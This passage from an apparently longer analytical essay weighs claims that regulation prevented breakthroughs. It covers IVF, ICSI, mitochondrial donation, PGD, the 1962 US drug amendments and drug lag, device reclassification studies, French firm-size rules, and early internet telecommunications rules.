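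None of this made IVF illegal. Howard and Georgeanna Jones, who had retired from Johns Hopkins University, set up a privately funded clinic in Norfolk, Virginia. The state had to certify that the clinic was needed, and opponents fought it at a public hearing in 1979, but it opened in early 1980. Elizabeth Carr, the first American IVF baby, was born on 28 December 1981. This is a problem for the claim that the American rule prevented a breakthrough, because legislators deliberately left this route open. Cook-Deegan says that they never expected bans on funding to block all IVF research and knew that private work was going on.

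The rule did change who did the research and who paid for it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the moratorium had removed the government's most direct means of influencing embryo research and infertility treatment. Cook-Deegan, who quotes that passage, adds that most of the work moved to private centres, which relied on clinical fees and donations and were outside the research mainstream. The government could no longer control or monitor the research.

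Many people were willing to pay those fees. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Infertility* (1988) estimates that visits to doctors about infertility rose from about 600,000 in 1968 to 1.6 million in 1984, although the share of couples who were infertile had not grown. A clinic that depends on fees has a strong reason to study whatever raises its pregnancy rate, but less reason to pay for basic work on embryos or to follow children for twenty years. The American rule probably reduced research of that kind the most, but it is difficult to count studies that nobody did.

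Researchers may also have avoided work that the rule did not cover. The regulations defined a fetus as beginning at implantation, when the embryo attaches to the womb. They prohibited federal funding of IVF, but arguably not of research on an embryo created with private money. Cook-Deegan notes that nobody tested this interpretation. He found that although many scientists thought the funding ban unwise, they generally obeyed it, partly out of respect for the law and partly for fear that a breach would damage other research. He mentions one possible exception, the work of Mark Hughes in the 1990s, but the facts were still unclear when he wrote.

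### First births by country

The dates of the first IVF births do not line up with the rules.

| Country | First reported IVF birth | Rules and public support at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | July 1978 | No IVF statute; the MRC had refused funds |
| India | October 1978, disputed | No IVF statute |
| Australia | June 1980 | No IVF statute; Victoria passed one in 1984 |
| United States | December 1981 | No ban; no federal funds for IVF research |
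| France | February 1982 | No IVF statute; a state research institute employed the team's biologist |
| West Germany | April 1982 | No IVF statute; a strict embryo law followed in 1990 |

The Indian case is disputed because a committee appointed by the state government did not believe Subhash Mukherjee, the Calcutta doctor who announced the birth. Indian scientists later examined his notes and credited him.

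The first American IVF birth came 41 months after Britain's and 18 months after Australia's. Anyone who blames the funding rule for that delay has to explain why France, where the state paid for some of the work, was two months later still. Britain had also refused to fund its own pioneers. From these six dates alone, one would conclude that public funding made no difference, or even that refusing it helped, which is hardly believable.

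The dates rule out the claim that the American block on federal funds prevented IVF in the United States or delayed it by a decade. They don't show whether, with federal money, American doctors would have succeeded in 1976 or in 1980. Landrum Shettles of Columbia University had already tried in 1973, when he put one couple's eggs and sperm together in a New York hospital. His department head stopped the experiment because the hospital's committee on human research had not approved it. The attempt was so crude that it would probably have failed anyway, but the case shows that a hospital's own procedures can stop an experiment without any national rule.

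The date of the first birth is also a narrow measure. It shows when one team succeeded, but not how soon ordinary patients could get the treatment, how safe it was or how much it cost. A rule could leave that date unchanged and still prevent most couples from getting IVF for years.

### Victoria's law and sperm injection

Australia offers a clearer test because the rule was a statute and the scientists it covered were among the best in the world. *International Developments*, an appendix to the 1988 report on infertility, describes the Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act, which Victoria, the state that includes Melbourne, passed in 1984. The act banned creating embryos for research and allowed research on embryos left over from treatment only if a state committee had approved the experiment.

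At that time IVF did little for men whose sperm could not get into an egg. In 1987, researchers at Monash University in Melbourne reported that they had fertilised human eggs by placing a single sperm under each egg's outer shell. In 1992 a team in Brussels reported the first births from a better technique, injecting the sperm into the egg itself. Most IVF treatment worldwide now uses this method, called ICSI. Belgium had no statute on embryo research at the time, so the claim would be that Victoria's law prevented researchers in Melbourne from inventing ICSI.

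The law covered the work. To find out whether an injected egg develops normally, scientists have to make an embryo and examine it, and that embryo is not left over from anyone's treatment. The appendix describes the same problem with freezing eggs, which the law effectively forbade because doctors would have had to study the resulting embryos for damage. Australian clinics also seem to have obeyed rules. A 1985 survey found that they followed the national ethics guidelines, except that some of their committees lacked the required lay members.

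But Victoria amended the act in 1987 to permit approved research on eggs during the first day or so of fertilisation, before the chromosomes of egg and sperm combine. That gave the Monash team a partial way around the ban. Other states had no such statute in the mid-1980s. In Sydney a hospital ethics committee could approve embryo research under the national guidelines, and no team there invented ICSI either. In 1988 the Norfolk clinic in Virginia, where Victoria's law did not apply, injected sperm directly into human eggs and saw early signs of fertilisation, but did not go on to a pregnancy.

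Gianpiero Palermo discovered ICSI in Brussels by accident. He was placing sperm under the egg's shell, as the Monash team had, when he pierced the egg itself and found that it fertilised. We can't say that anyone in Melbourne was about to make the same mistake, but a laboratory that carries out hundreds of injections has more lucky accidents than one that has to apply to a committee for each new experiment. I think the law probably slowed the Monash team, but the evidence that it kept the team from discovering ICSI is weak, and patients everywhere had the technique soon after 1992 anyway. The committee's files would help, since they should show what the team asked to do, when it asked and how long it waited for an answer.

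### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into an egg from a woman with healthy mitochondria, so the child has the parents' main genes and the donor's mitochondria.

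Cook-Deegan discussed the idea in 1997, after researchers had proposed it for patients. He thought it was very likely a crime in Germany and seemed to fall outside what Britain's licensing authority could permit. In the United States, a private clinic could probably go ahead without national review, because the technique did not involve recombinant DNA. American clinics did try something similar. From 1996, a New Jersey team injected small amounts of material from donor eggs into patients' eggs, and babies were born as a result. The injections continued until 2001, when the FDA told clinics they would need its permission.

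The two countries then changed places. In 2015 the British Parliament approved regulations that let the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority license mitochondrial donation to prevent serious disease. That December, Congress added a clause to a spending law that stops the FDA from considering any application to use embryos with heritable genetic changes, and it has renewed the clause since. In July 2025 a team in Newcastle reported eight healthy babies born to seven women after mitochondrial donation. No American clinic has lawfully used the technique on patients since the clause took effect.

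This comparison is better evidence than the dates of the first IVF births, because both countries had the necessary science. A team in Oregon had produced healthy monkeys by a similar method in 2009. The difference in outcome also follows directly from the wording of the rules. The claim that the budget clause has prevented American patients from having this treatment at home is very probably true.

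The American rule did not prevent the breakthrough. The first baby was born in April 2016, before any in Britain. John Zhang, who ran a clinic in New York, made the embryo there and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece later used similar methods, mainly for infertility. The rule moved the work abroad, to places with less oversight, which also affected what people learned from it. The parents of the boy from the Mexican clinic declined further routine tests of his mitochondria, whereas the Newcastle team is following its children's health as part of the programme.

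### Can a licensing system make a breakthrough possible?

Supporters of regulation sometimes cite Newcastle as a breakthrough that would not have happened without a licensing system. They can point out that British scientists had public trust, a legal framework and funders who knew the work was lawful. But Britain's own embryo law, passed in 1990, had kept the technique out of clinics for years. People who disagree about whether licensing helped are often using different baselines. The 2015 licensing rules made possible a treatment that the 1990 law had banned, but they may have slowed it compared with having no rule at all. The team needed a licence for the clinic and then approval for each patient, and ten years passed between the vote and the published results.

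IVF, the Norfolk clinic's first baby and ICSI were all achieved without a licensing system, so a licence is not necessary for a breakthrough in this field. The better argument for licensing is that it helps where the alternative is a ban or a legal vacuum in which nobody dares to proceed. For example, regulations made approval possible only through the Ethics Advisory Board, so funding ended when the board ceased to exist. Similarly, judges blocked the Hoechst insulin plant in Frankfurt because they found no statute that allowed it.

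In Britain, the threat of a ban may have sped up the development of preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), which means testing an IVF embryo for an inherited disease before placing it in the womb. Edwards and a student had shown in 1968 that rabbit embryos could be sexed and then transferred, and the rejected MRC application of 1971 included the idea. But hardly anyone worked on it in humans until 1986. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) attributes the change largely to politics.

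In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing regulated embryo research, and many members of Parliament were hostile to the idea. Early in 1985 Enoch Powell, a veteran MP, nearly got a ban passed. Powell loathed embryo research but approved of PGD, which could prevent inherited disease. Campaigners therefore stressed that PGD depended on embryo research, and Powell asked them for evidence that anyone was working on it. Scientists held two meetings on PGD in late 1986, and the number of projects grew soon after. In 1990 a London team led by Robert Winston announced the first pregnancies after PGD, five days before a decisive Commons vote that allowed embryo research under licence.

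Another explanation for the timing is that scientists had recently invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies tiny amounts of DNA until there is enough to test. This mattered because an embryo has only a few cells to spare. At one of the 1986 meetings, Edwards reportedly danced around the room when he heard how few cells the new method needed, because he had thought the problem was hopeless. Winston's team used PCR, but Theodosiou and Johnson answer that other methods were already available. Scientists had determined the sex of cattle embryos from seven to ten cells, and Marilyn Monk in London had enzyme tests sensitive enough for a single cell. Monk's group did not mention PGD in its papers until 1987, when it used those tests to develop PGD in mice.

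That is a good reply, because the change in what Monk's group wrote about does not depend on PCR. Politics probably gave scientists a reason to work on PGD, and PCR gave them an easier way to do it. Without either one, PGD would probably have come later. Still, the danger of a ban and the campaign against it spurred the scientists before any licensing system was in force. Anyone who cites PGD as a success for regulation has to accept that the threat worked because researchers thought they might lose, and that they nearly did.

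### Few countries, closely linked

Only a handful of countries had the scientists to attempt IVF in the 1970s, and each of the later comparisons rests on two or three places. With so few cases, luck alone can produce large gaps in timing. In Oldham, 112 attempted transfers led to two births, or about 1.8 per cent. If every transfer had that chance, one team in ten would have its first success within six transfers, and another one in ten would still be waiting after 127. At Oldham's pace of roughly 16 transfers a year, those waits would be a few months and almost eight years. The real chance changed as methods improved, but the calculation shows how little can be concluded from an 18-month gap between Australia and the United States.

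Countries also differ in ways that affect both their rules and their results. Victoria passed the most extensive law in Australia because its scientists were ahead in IVF, so there was more to regulate. Britain passed its 1990 act for much the same reason. A simple comparison could suggest that strict laws produce good science, when it was mostly the good science that led to the strict laws.

Research in these countries was also connected. Edwards spent six weeks in 1965 working with the Joneses at Johns Hopkins, who supplied him with human eggs, and spent the next summer in North Carolina trying to fertilise human eggs. The Ford Foundation and Howell were American. Alan Trounson, a leader of the Melbourne team, had done research in Cambridge. Before the Joneses opened their clinic, they could read how Edwards and Steptoe had succeeded. The 41-month gap therefore partly measures how fast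 American doctors could copy a British success to which American doctors had contributed.

Comparing countries can understate how much a strict rule would delay a technology if every country adopted it, because people in a strict country may be relying on one with looser rules. If Britain, Australia and Belgium had all followed Germany's 1990 law, which forbids creating embryos for research, ICSI and PGD might have arrived much later for everyone. These comparisons can't show how much later, because patients in the strict countries could always go elsewhere for treatment.

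## Drug and device approval: statistical studies

Only a handful of first IVF births can be compared. But drug companies introduced several hundred new medicines before and after a 1962 change in American law, and economists have been counting them for more than fifty years.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Under a 1938 law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the FDA that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

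Thalidomide was a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal launched in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness before anyone realised that it harms embryos, and more than 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs or other defects. The Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA as a medical officer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She had not approved the drug when Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. Merrell had meanwhile given about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients. Investigators later linked birth defects in 17 American children to thalidomide. In West Germany, which had about a quarter as many births a year, the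 drug harmed several thousand children.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 without getting a law passed. After the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments within three months. Companies now had to supply scientific evidence that a drug was effective. Before testing a drug on people, they had to send the FDA their animal results and a plan for the trials. The FDA gained control over advertising claims for prescription drugs, and drugs were no longer approved automatically if the agency didn't object.

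Defenders of the amendments often cite thalidomide as the kind of harm they prevent, which is a version of the mirror claim. In a reply quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson point out that thalidomide did what its makers promised, so an effectiveness test would not have caught it, and that the FDA could already reject an unsafe drug under the 1938 law. They are right about effectiveness, and Kelsey did stop the drug under the old law. But other parts of the amendments do bear on thalidomide. A company that had to file a plan before human trials could hardly have handed out 2.5 million tablets so casually, and under the old law a less stubborn officer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. Neither law required companies to test drugs on pregnant animals, which the FDA began to ask for in the following years.

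### Peltzman's forecast

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of how many new drugs companies would have introduced if Congress had not amended the drug law in 1962. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single active compound that nobody had sold before. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes his model, which assumes that companies respond, after a delay, to the size of their market. Peltzman measured market size by such things as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to forecast the years after the amendments.

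*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports a forecast of 41 new drugs a year and an actual figure of 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that consumers were losing about as much as they would from a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) put the net cost, in sickness and deaths that the missing drugs could have prevented, at $300–400 million a year.

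Milton Friedman publicised the result in *Newsweek*, but a 1977 article from the Cato Institute described the policy community's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly". The White House was more receptive, and Mulligan notes that the president's economic reports of 1975, 1987 and 1989 all cited Peltzman.

The main weakness of Peltzman's model is that it considers only demand. Grabowski and colleagues list several other reasons why companies might have introduced fewer drugs in the 1960s. Chemists may have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Safety tests were becoming more sophisticated and more expensive, and companies might have run them without any law, to protect their reputations. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even if the FDA's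 whole staff "had gone fishing". Each of these factors would lower the actual count of new drugs but not the forecast, so Peltzman's method would wrongly include their effects in its estimate of the law's effect.

The decline in new drugs also began before the 1962 amendments. Peltzman's averages are 39 new drugs a year in 1951–54, 42 in 1955–58 and 44 in 1959–62, then 17 in 1963–66 and 15 in 1967–70. But the annual counts peaked in 1959 and had fallen by about half by 1962. President Kennedy signed the amendments that October, too late for them to explain most of the year's drop. New combinations of existing drugs had also declined, from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62. With the 1962 level of roughly 25 new drugs as the baseline, instead of 41, the loss is about 9 a year instead of 25. That baseline may be too low, since 1962 was the year of the thalidomide scandal in America.

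### Fewer drugs, or fewer useless drugs?

The FDA first answered its critics by arguing that the lost drugs did not matter. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that the rate of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues, who also looked at sales, replied that experts had no agreed list of important drugs and that most academic lists showed a decline.

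| Period | New chemical entities | Average yearly sales per drug, first three years | Share of all prescription-type drug sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | $1.7 million | 20.0% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | $2.7 million | 8.6% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | $3.2 million | 5.5% |

Between the first period and the last, the number of new drugs fell by 67 per cent. But each new drug sold more, so the combined early sales of new drugs fell by only 40 per cent, from about $407 million a year to $242 million. Their share of the market fell by 72 per cent, because sales of older drugs were growing quickly. The loss therefore looks much smaller than the drop in the number of drugs when measured by sales, and slightly larger when measured by market share. None of these figures reflects the value of a drug that saves a few hundred people with a rare disease.

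Another objection is that many of the earlier drugs did not work, so a lower count was what Congress wanted. The FDA had to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products covered by the review effective and 1,051 not effective, about a third of those it had decided on. The other 167 were still pending.

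Peltzman's figure was much lower. Using ratings from hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association, he found that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. The two figures measure different things because Peltzman looked at new compounds, whereas the FDA's list included many combinations and rival versions of old ones. Failing the FDA's review meant that the evidence for a drug did not meet the legal standard, which does not prove that the drug had no effect.

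The FDA's higher figure still leaves a loss of good drugs. If a third of the 41 drugs a year that Peltzman forecast would have been useless, about 28 would have been good. Companies introduced 16, so even if all of those worked, the loss is 12 good drugs a year, or a little over 40 per cent.

### Britain and the drug lag

A researcher using a forecast has to guess what would have happened without the law, but another country may provide some evidence. Britain had good medical schools, a strong drug industry and its own thalidomide victims. In 1963 it began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale, as the United States had done since 1938, but it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

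In a 1973 study, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the new drugs that reached Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. This gap, known as the drug lag, was much larger for heart drugs than for antibiotics. Grabowski and colleagues note that it is presumably much easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does. The pattern supports the view that the effectiveness rule caused some of the lag, since a general shortage of ideas would not obviously affect heart drugs more in one country than in the other.

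An approval lag can also protect patients. Practolol, a beta blocker for heart conditions, went on sale in Britain in 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and the maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Americans avoided this harm, but they also waited until 1981 for the FDA to approve a beta blocker for preventing deaths after a heart attack, a use that European trials had supported for years.

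Grabowski and colleagues made a different comparison with Britain, counting the drugs that each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home per million 1963 dollars of research spending.

| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, a research dollar produced about a sixth as many drugs as before in the United States and about a third as many in Britain. Causes other than American law were clearly making drugs harder to find. If the British decline shows how much those causes reduced American output, the rest of the American decline doubled the cost of each new drug. In more careful statistical estimates, the law raised the cost to between 1.8 and 2.3 times its earlier level, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise in the first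 decade.

The last row of the table is a small test of the explanation. After Britain's own effectiveness rule took effect in 1971, British productivity fell by 58 per cent and American productivity by 26 per cent.

American rules probably affected Britain too, because British companies developed many drugs with American customers in mind. That would steepen the British decline and make the estimated effect of the amendments too small. Grabowski and colleagues accepted this because they wanted an estimate that erred on the low side. But the method may also overstate the effect, because it treats 1962 as a year under the new law, although the amendments came in October, and uses only two years for its British starting point.

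Even with a sound estimate of cost, an economist can't calculate how many drugs were lost without knowing how strongly companies respond when inventing becomes less rewarding. Estimates of that response vary widely. In one part of his paper, Mulligan uses an elasticity of 0.06 to 0.08, which means that a 10 per cent fall in the reward would reduce the number of new drugs by less than 1 per cent. He obtained it by assuming that patents last about as long as they should. He also cites a 2004 study by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who found that new drugs responded to market size with an elasticity of 4 to 6. On that figure, a market 10 per cent smaller would lose between a third and a half of its new drugs.

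### Medical devices

Research on devices has gone further, because the FDA regulates thousands of types separately and has changed the rules for some but not others. The FDA puts devices in three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally require clinical evidence and approval before sale. For most Class II devices, the manufacturer need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most Class I devices require little more than factory registration.

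Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring out a new kind of device spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed it. This implies approval times of roughly 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern estimated that such a delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

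Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, but fell when the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. Much of the pioneer's wait therefore seems to come from uncertainty over the requirements, which regulators can reduce without lowering the requirements themselves. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which would make sense if they find a long wait harder to pay for. Critics of regulation worry most about these companies, so the finding gives some support to the idea that approval rules discourage new kinds of product, though it doesn't identify any device that was never made.

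Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the effects of the FDA moving device types to a less strictly regulated class. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II on the agency's own initiative, and 56 went from Class II to Class I. Rogers used difference-in-differences, comparing each type with several sets of similar devices that had not been reclassified at that point, including some that the FDA reclassified later. The groups had followed similar trends in the decade before the change.

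After a move from Class III to Class II, patents and submissions of new devices rose by between 140 and 337 per cent, depending on the comparison group, from a baseline of about eight patents and one submission a year for each device type. The number of companies entering that were new to the FDA rose from about one to about seven per device type every ten years. The later patents received two to three times as many citations from other patents. Moves from Class II to Class I had weaker effects on invention. Patents rose by 62 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant in the comparison that Rogers prefers.

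The timing helps to distinguish devices that the old rules delayed from those they prevented. Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, which suggests that many of the devices already existed, either unreleased or on sale in Europe, and that the old rules had delayed or relocated them. Patents rose gradually over the following years, as they would if the change had prompted new research.

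Safety did not get clearly worse. For devices that went from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries, although his preferred comparison suggests hospitalisations may have risen. For those that went from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent. He attributes this to companies losing a legal defence. In the 1990s, a company that had complied with FDA review could often cite its compliance when an injured patient sued, and without that defence companies had more reason to be careful. The gains were larger among big companies, which cannot escape damages by going bankrupt. Devices that had already lost the defence showed no improvement when the FDA later reclassified them, which is consistent with his explanation.

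This is the best evidence so far that a particular approval rule held back invention, but it covers a selected group. The FDA chose established types of device that had caused little harm. Rogers says his estimates concern improvements to existing technologies, not the emergence of radically new ones, so they don't support the claim that device regulation would have prevented the first pacemaker. The milder claim that heavy rules delayed better contact lenses has good support. The FDA took nearly a decade to reclassify the lenses, and one of the patents that followed was worth about $930 million, judging by the rise in its owner's share price.

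Europe instead adopted a stricter device law, which has applied since 2021. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) concedes that until recently the evidence that this law reduces innovation came largely from companies' own reports. It says that two contributions in 2026 changed that. The first is an economic model in which a longer assessment uses up more of a device's patent life. The model estimates that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort by 13.5 per cent. But it assumes that delay reduces incentives, so it cannot test whether that is true, and the size of the estimated effect depends on its inputs. The second is a survey of manufacturers, which again relies on companies' own reports. A study like Rogers's that used European devices not subject to the new rules as the comparison would be more convincing.

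### French firms with 49 employees

Average effects may conceal a difference between minor and major inventions. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, looked for that difference in the effects of French labour law. A French firm that reaches 50 employees takes on new duties, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of the payroll. Many firms stay just below that size.

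The share of firms that patent drops sharply just before 50 employees. Firms there might differ for other reasons, so the economists also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms usually patented more, but those just under the threshold responded much less. Using these patterns in a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce French innovation by 5.7 per cent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

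The loss was confined to incremental inventions. Aghion and colleagues compared the 10 per cent of patents most cited by later patents with the rest. Near the threshold, the response to growing demand fell sharply for the ordinary patents and barely changed for the top tenth. They got similar results when they judged novelty from the patents' wording. They argue that a small improvement might push a firm to 51 employees, where the extra profit doesn't cover the cost of the new duties, whereas a major invention would take it well past 50 and make the duties worth paying for.

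If this held for other rules, it would count heavily against prevention claims, because those claims are about major inventions. But Aghion and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney, who compared the subsidiaries of multinational companies across countries and found the reverse. Strict job protection reduced radical innovation and did not affect incremental innovation. A works council is also a different burden from drug approval. A company pays for the council however inventive it is, but it has to seek approval for every new product, and Stern's pioneers waited longest.

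### Would penicillin or aspirin pass today?

People who want lighter drug regulation often say that the FDA would not approve penicillin today, because it kills guinea pigs. It does kill them, by destroying their normal gut bacteria and letting others grow that produce a deadly toxin. Howard Florey, who led the Oxford team that turned penicillin into a medicine, made a careful version of the claim in the 1950s. He said that if his team had tested it only on guinea pigs, they would have judged it toxic and probably never tried it on people.

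On 25 May 1940, Florey's team at Oxford gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. The team also checked for toxic effects in rats and cats. American researchers reported in 1943 that penicillin killed guinea pigs, but doctors already had good results in patients by then, so the finding changed little.

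The claim that current rules would have stopped penicillin assumes that they require tests in guinea pigs, and they don't. Under international guidelines that the FDA follows, a company normally tests repeated doses of a new drug in two species, a rodent and a non-rodent. Most companies choose rats and dogs. In 2022 Congress also removed the wording in the drug law that called for animal tests, so companies may offer other evidence. A company whose drug killed guinea pigs would have to report the deaths, but reviewers would weigh them against the results in other species and the danger of the disease. Ampicillin and amoxicillin, two close relatives of penicillin, can also kill guinea pigs, and the FDA approved both after 1962.

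The effectiveness rule would not have been much of an obstacle either. In 1945 Congress ordered the FDA to certify the safety and effectiveness of penicillin products, 17 years before it required proof of effectiveness for other drugs, and penicillin sales kept growing.

Delay is a more serious possibility. In February 1941, nine months after the mouse experiment, the team injected a dying policeman, Albert Alexander, with penicillin powder that was mostly impurities. Ordinary modern rules would first require manufacturing controls and several weeks of animal studies. But the FDA can allow an unapproved drug for a single dying patient, often within days. Alexander improved, then died when the team ran out of penicillin. Manufacturing remained the main limit on penicillin's use until about 1944, and a company could have done much of the testing while it built the factories.

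The case against aspirin is stronger in one respect, because a modern company would certainly find its problems. Aspirin causes stomach bleeding, and high doses cause malformations in the offspring of rats, a standard species for testing drugs in pregnancy. But the FDA often approves drugs with such problems and adds a warning. It approved ibuprofen in 1974 and naproxen in 1976, and both can cause stomach bleeding. In 1998 it approved even thalidomide, for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

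A drug maker would have no trouble showing that aspirin works. In a trial that reported in 1988, doctors gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 11.8 per cent of those without aspirin had died of heart attacks, strokes and similar causes, compared with 9.4 per cent of those who took it. The FDA would very probably approve aspirin as a prescription drug, but it would be less likely to allow over-the-counter sales from the start. Ibuprofen was available only by prescription in America for ten years, and aspirin might have had a similar wait.

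### Drugs that nobody can name

Peltzman's figures can be turned into a probability of necessity. If 41 drugs a year would have appeared without the amendments and 16 appeared with them, the chance that the amendments would have stopped any one of the 41 is at least 25 in 41, or 61 per cent. Someone might apply that figure to a famous 1950s drug and conclude that the amendments would probably have prevented it.

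That would be right only if the law was equally likely to stop every drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of the 41 are important and 36 are minor, and that the law stops 1 important drug and 24 minor ones. The total is still 25, but an important drug has only a 20 per cent chance of being stopped. The French results suggest a split of this kind. Under a different rule the split could go the other way, for example if long trials put companies off diseases that take years to develop and are the hardest to treat. A fall in the average is consistent with either split. To say that a rule would have stopped a particular drug, one needs to know how strong the drug's effect was, how much money its maker had, and what the rule would have required.

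A company's list of abandoned compounds doesn't show which drugs regulation stopped. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, which is critical of the FDA, only 11.8 per cent of the compounds that enter human testing reach the market. If a company blames regulation for dropping 100 compounds at that stage, about 88 of them would probably have failed anyway, and nobody knows which.

The loss to patients can be real even if nobody can list the missing drugs. If Peltzman's estimate were right, companies would have failed to introduce 25 drugs a year from 1963 to 1970, or 200 in all. Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), says that people who die waiting for a drug lie in an "invisible graveyard", and that officials therefore undercount them and lean towards delay. Officials will see the victims of a harmful drug they approved on television, but will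 probably never meet anyone who can prove that a good drug they delayed would have saved them.

The harm from delayed approval can sometimes be partly observed. Wardell could name the drugs that British patients had and American patients lacked, so doctors could argue about each one. The harm is even clearer for a vaccine in a pandemic, because the disease and its death toll are known. Mulligan estimated what a six-month delay to the COVID-19 vaccines would cost the United States. He took 250,000 deaths in six months, assumed that vaccines prevent 90 per cent of them, and valued each life at $2.1 million, a low figure that reflects the age and health of those who died. This gave a cost of about $470 billion. When he added the cost of closed schools, lost work and other ways of avoiding infection, his estimates ran from about $700 billion to $2 trillion.

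Six months is an assumed delay, chosen so that readers can scale it up or down, not a measurement of how long the FDA held up the vaccines. Moderna had its design in January 2020 and the FDA authorised the first vaccines that December, much faster than most experts had predicted. Some of that time went on trials that showed whether the vaccines worked, and without those results fewer people might have agreed to take them. Mulligan estimates the cost of each extra month of waiting but leaves the value of a regulator's reputation to future research.

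## The early internet: which rules existed and what changed

In 1995, nobody in the United States needed a federal agency's approval to open a website, whereas a company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug. Opponents of new technology rules often start from this contrast and argue that light regulation made the American internet and that heavier rules would have stopped it. But "light" is a label for a whole period, and American law affected the early internet in many ways. Several of the rules came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting.

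| Date | Rule | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | FCC's Carterfone decision | Let customers attach their own devices to telephone lines |
| 1971–86 | FCC's Computer Inquiries | Regulated telephone lines but not the data services that ran over them |
| 1983 | FCC exemption from access charges | Spared online services the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid |
| Until 1995 | NSFNET acceptable use policy | Kept ordinary business off the government's backbone network |
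| Until 2000 | Encryption export controls | Stopped American companies from freely selling strong encryption abroad |
| 1996 | Communications Decency Act | Made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online |
| 1996 | Section 230 | Shielded websites from liability for most of what their users post |
| 1997 | Framework for Global Electronic Commerce | Set out the Clinton administration's policy of avoiding unnecessary regulation |
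| 1998 | Copyright safe harbours | Shielded hosts that removed infringing material when its owner complained |

### Rules that opened the telephone network

Most households first reached the internet over a telephone line. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until 1984, barred customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter sold the Carterfone, a device that let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone, and AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used it. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach any device that did not harm the network. AT&T then required its own protective unit between the line and any outside equipment. Many computer users avoided the unit with an acoustic coupler, a pair of rubber cups that held the handset and passed data as sound. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced AT&T's requirement with a registration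 scheme, and manufacturers began to sell modems that plugged directly into the telephone socket.

In the Computer Inquiries, the FCC decided who could sell services over those lines. In 1980 it chose to keep regulating basic transmission but not "enhanced" services, which stored or processed information. A telephone company that owned lines had to sell transmission to outside services on the same terms as to its own. An internet provider in 1995 therefore needed no licence, but it depended on the FCC's rules for telephone companies.

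The 1983 exemption comes closest to a proper test because the FCC nearly ended it. The FCC required long-distance companies to pay local telephone companies by the minute for connecting calls, but it let online services rent ordinary business lines at a flat monthly price. In 1987 it proposed withdrawing the exemption. Computer users protested what they called a modem tax, and the FCC dropped the proposal in 1988. The proposed rule had a written text, it was clear whom it would cover, and the FCC could have adopted it.

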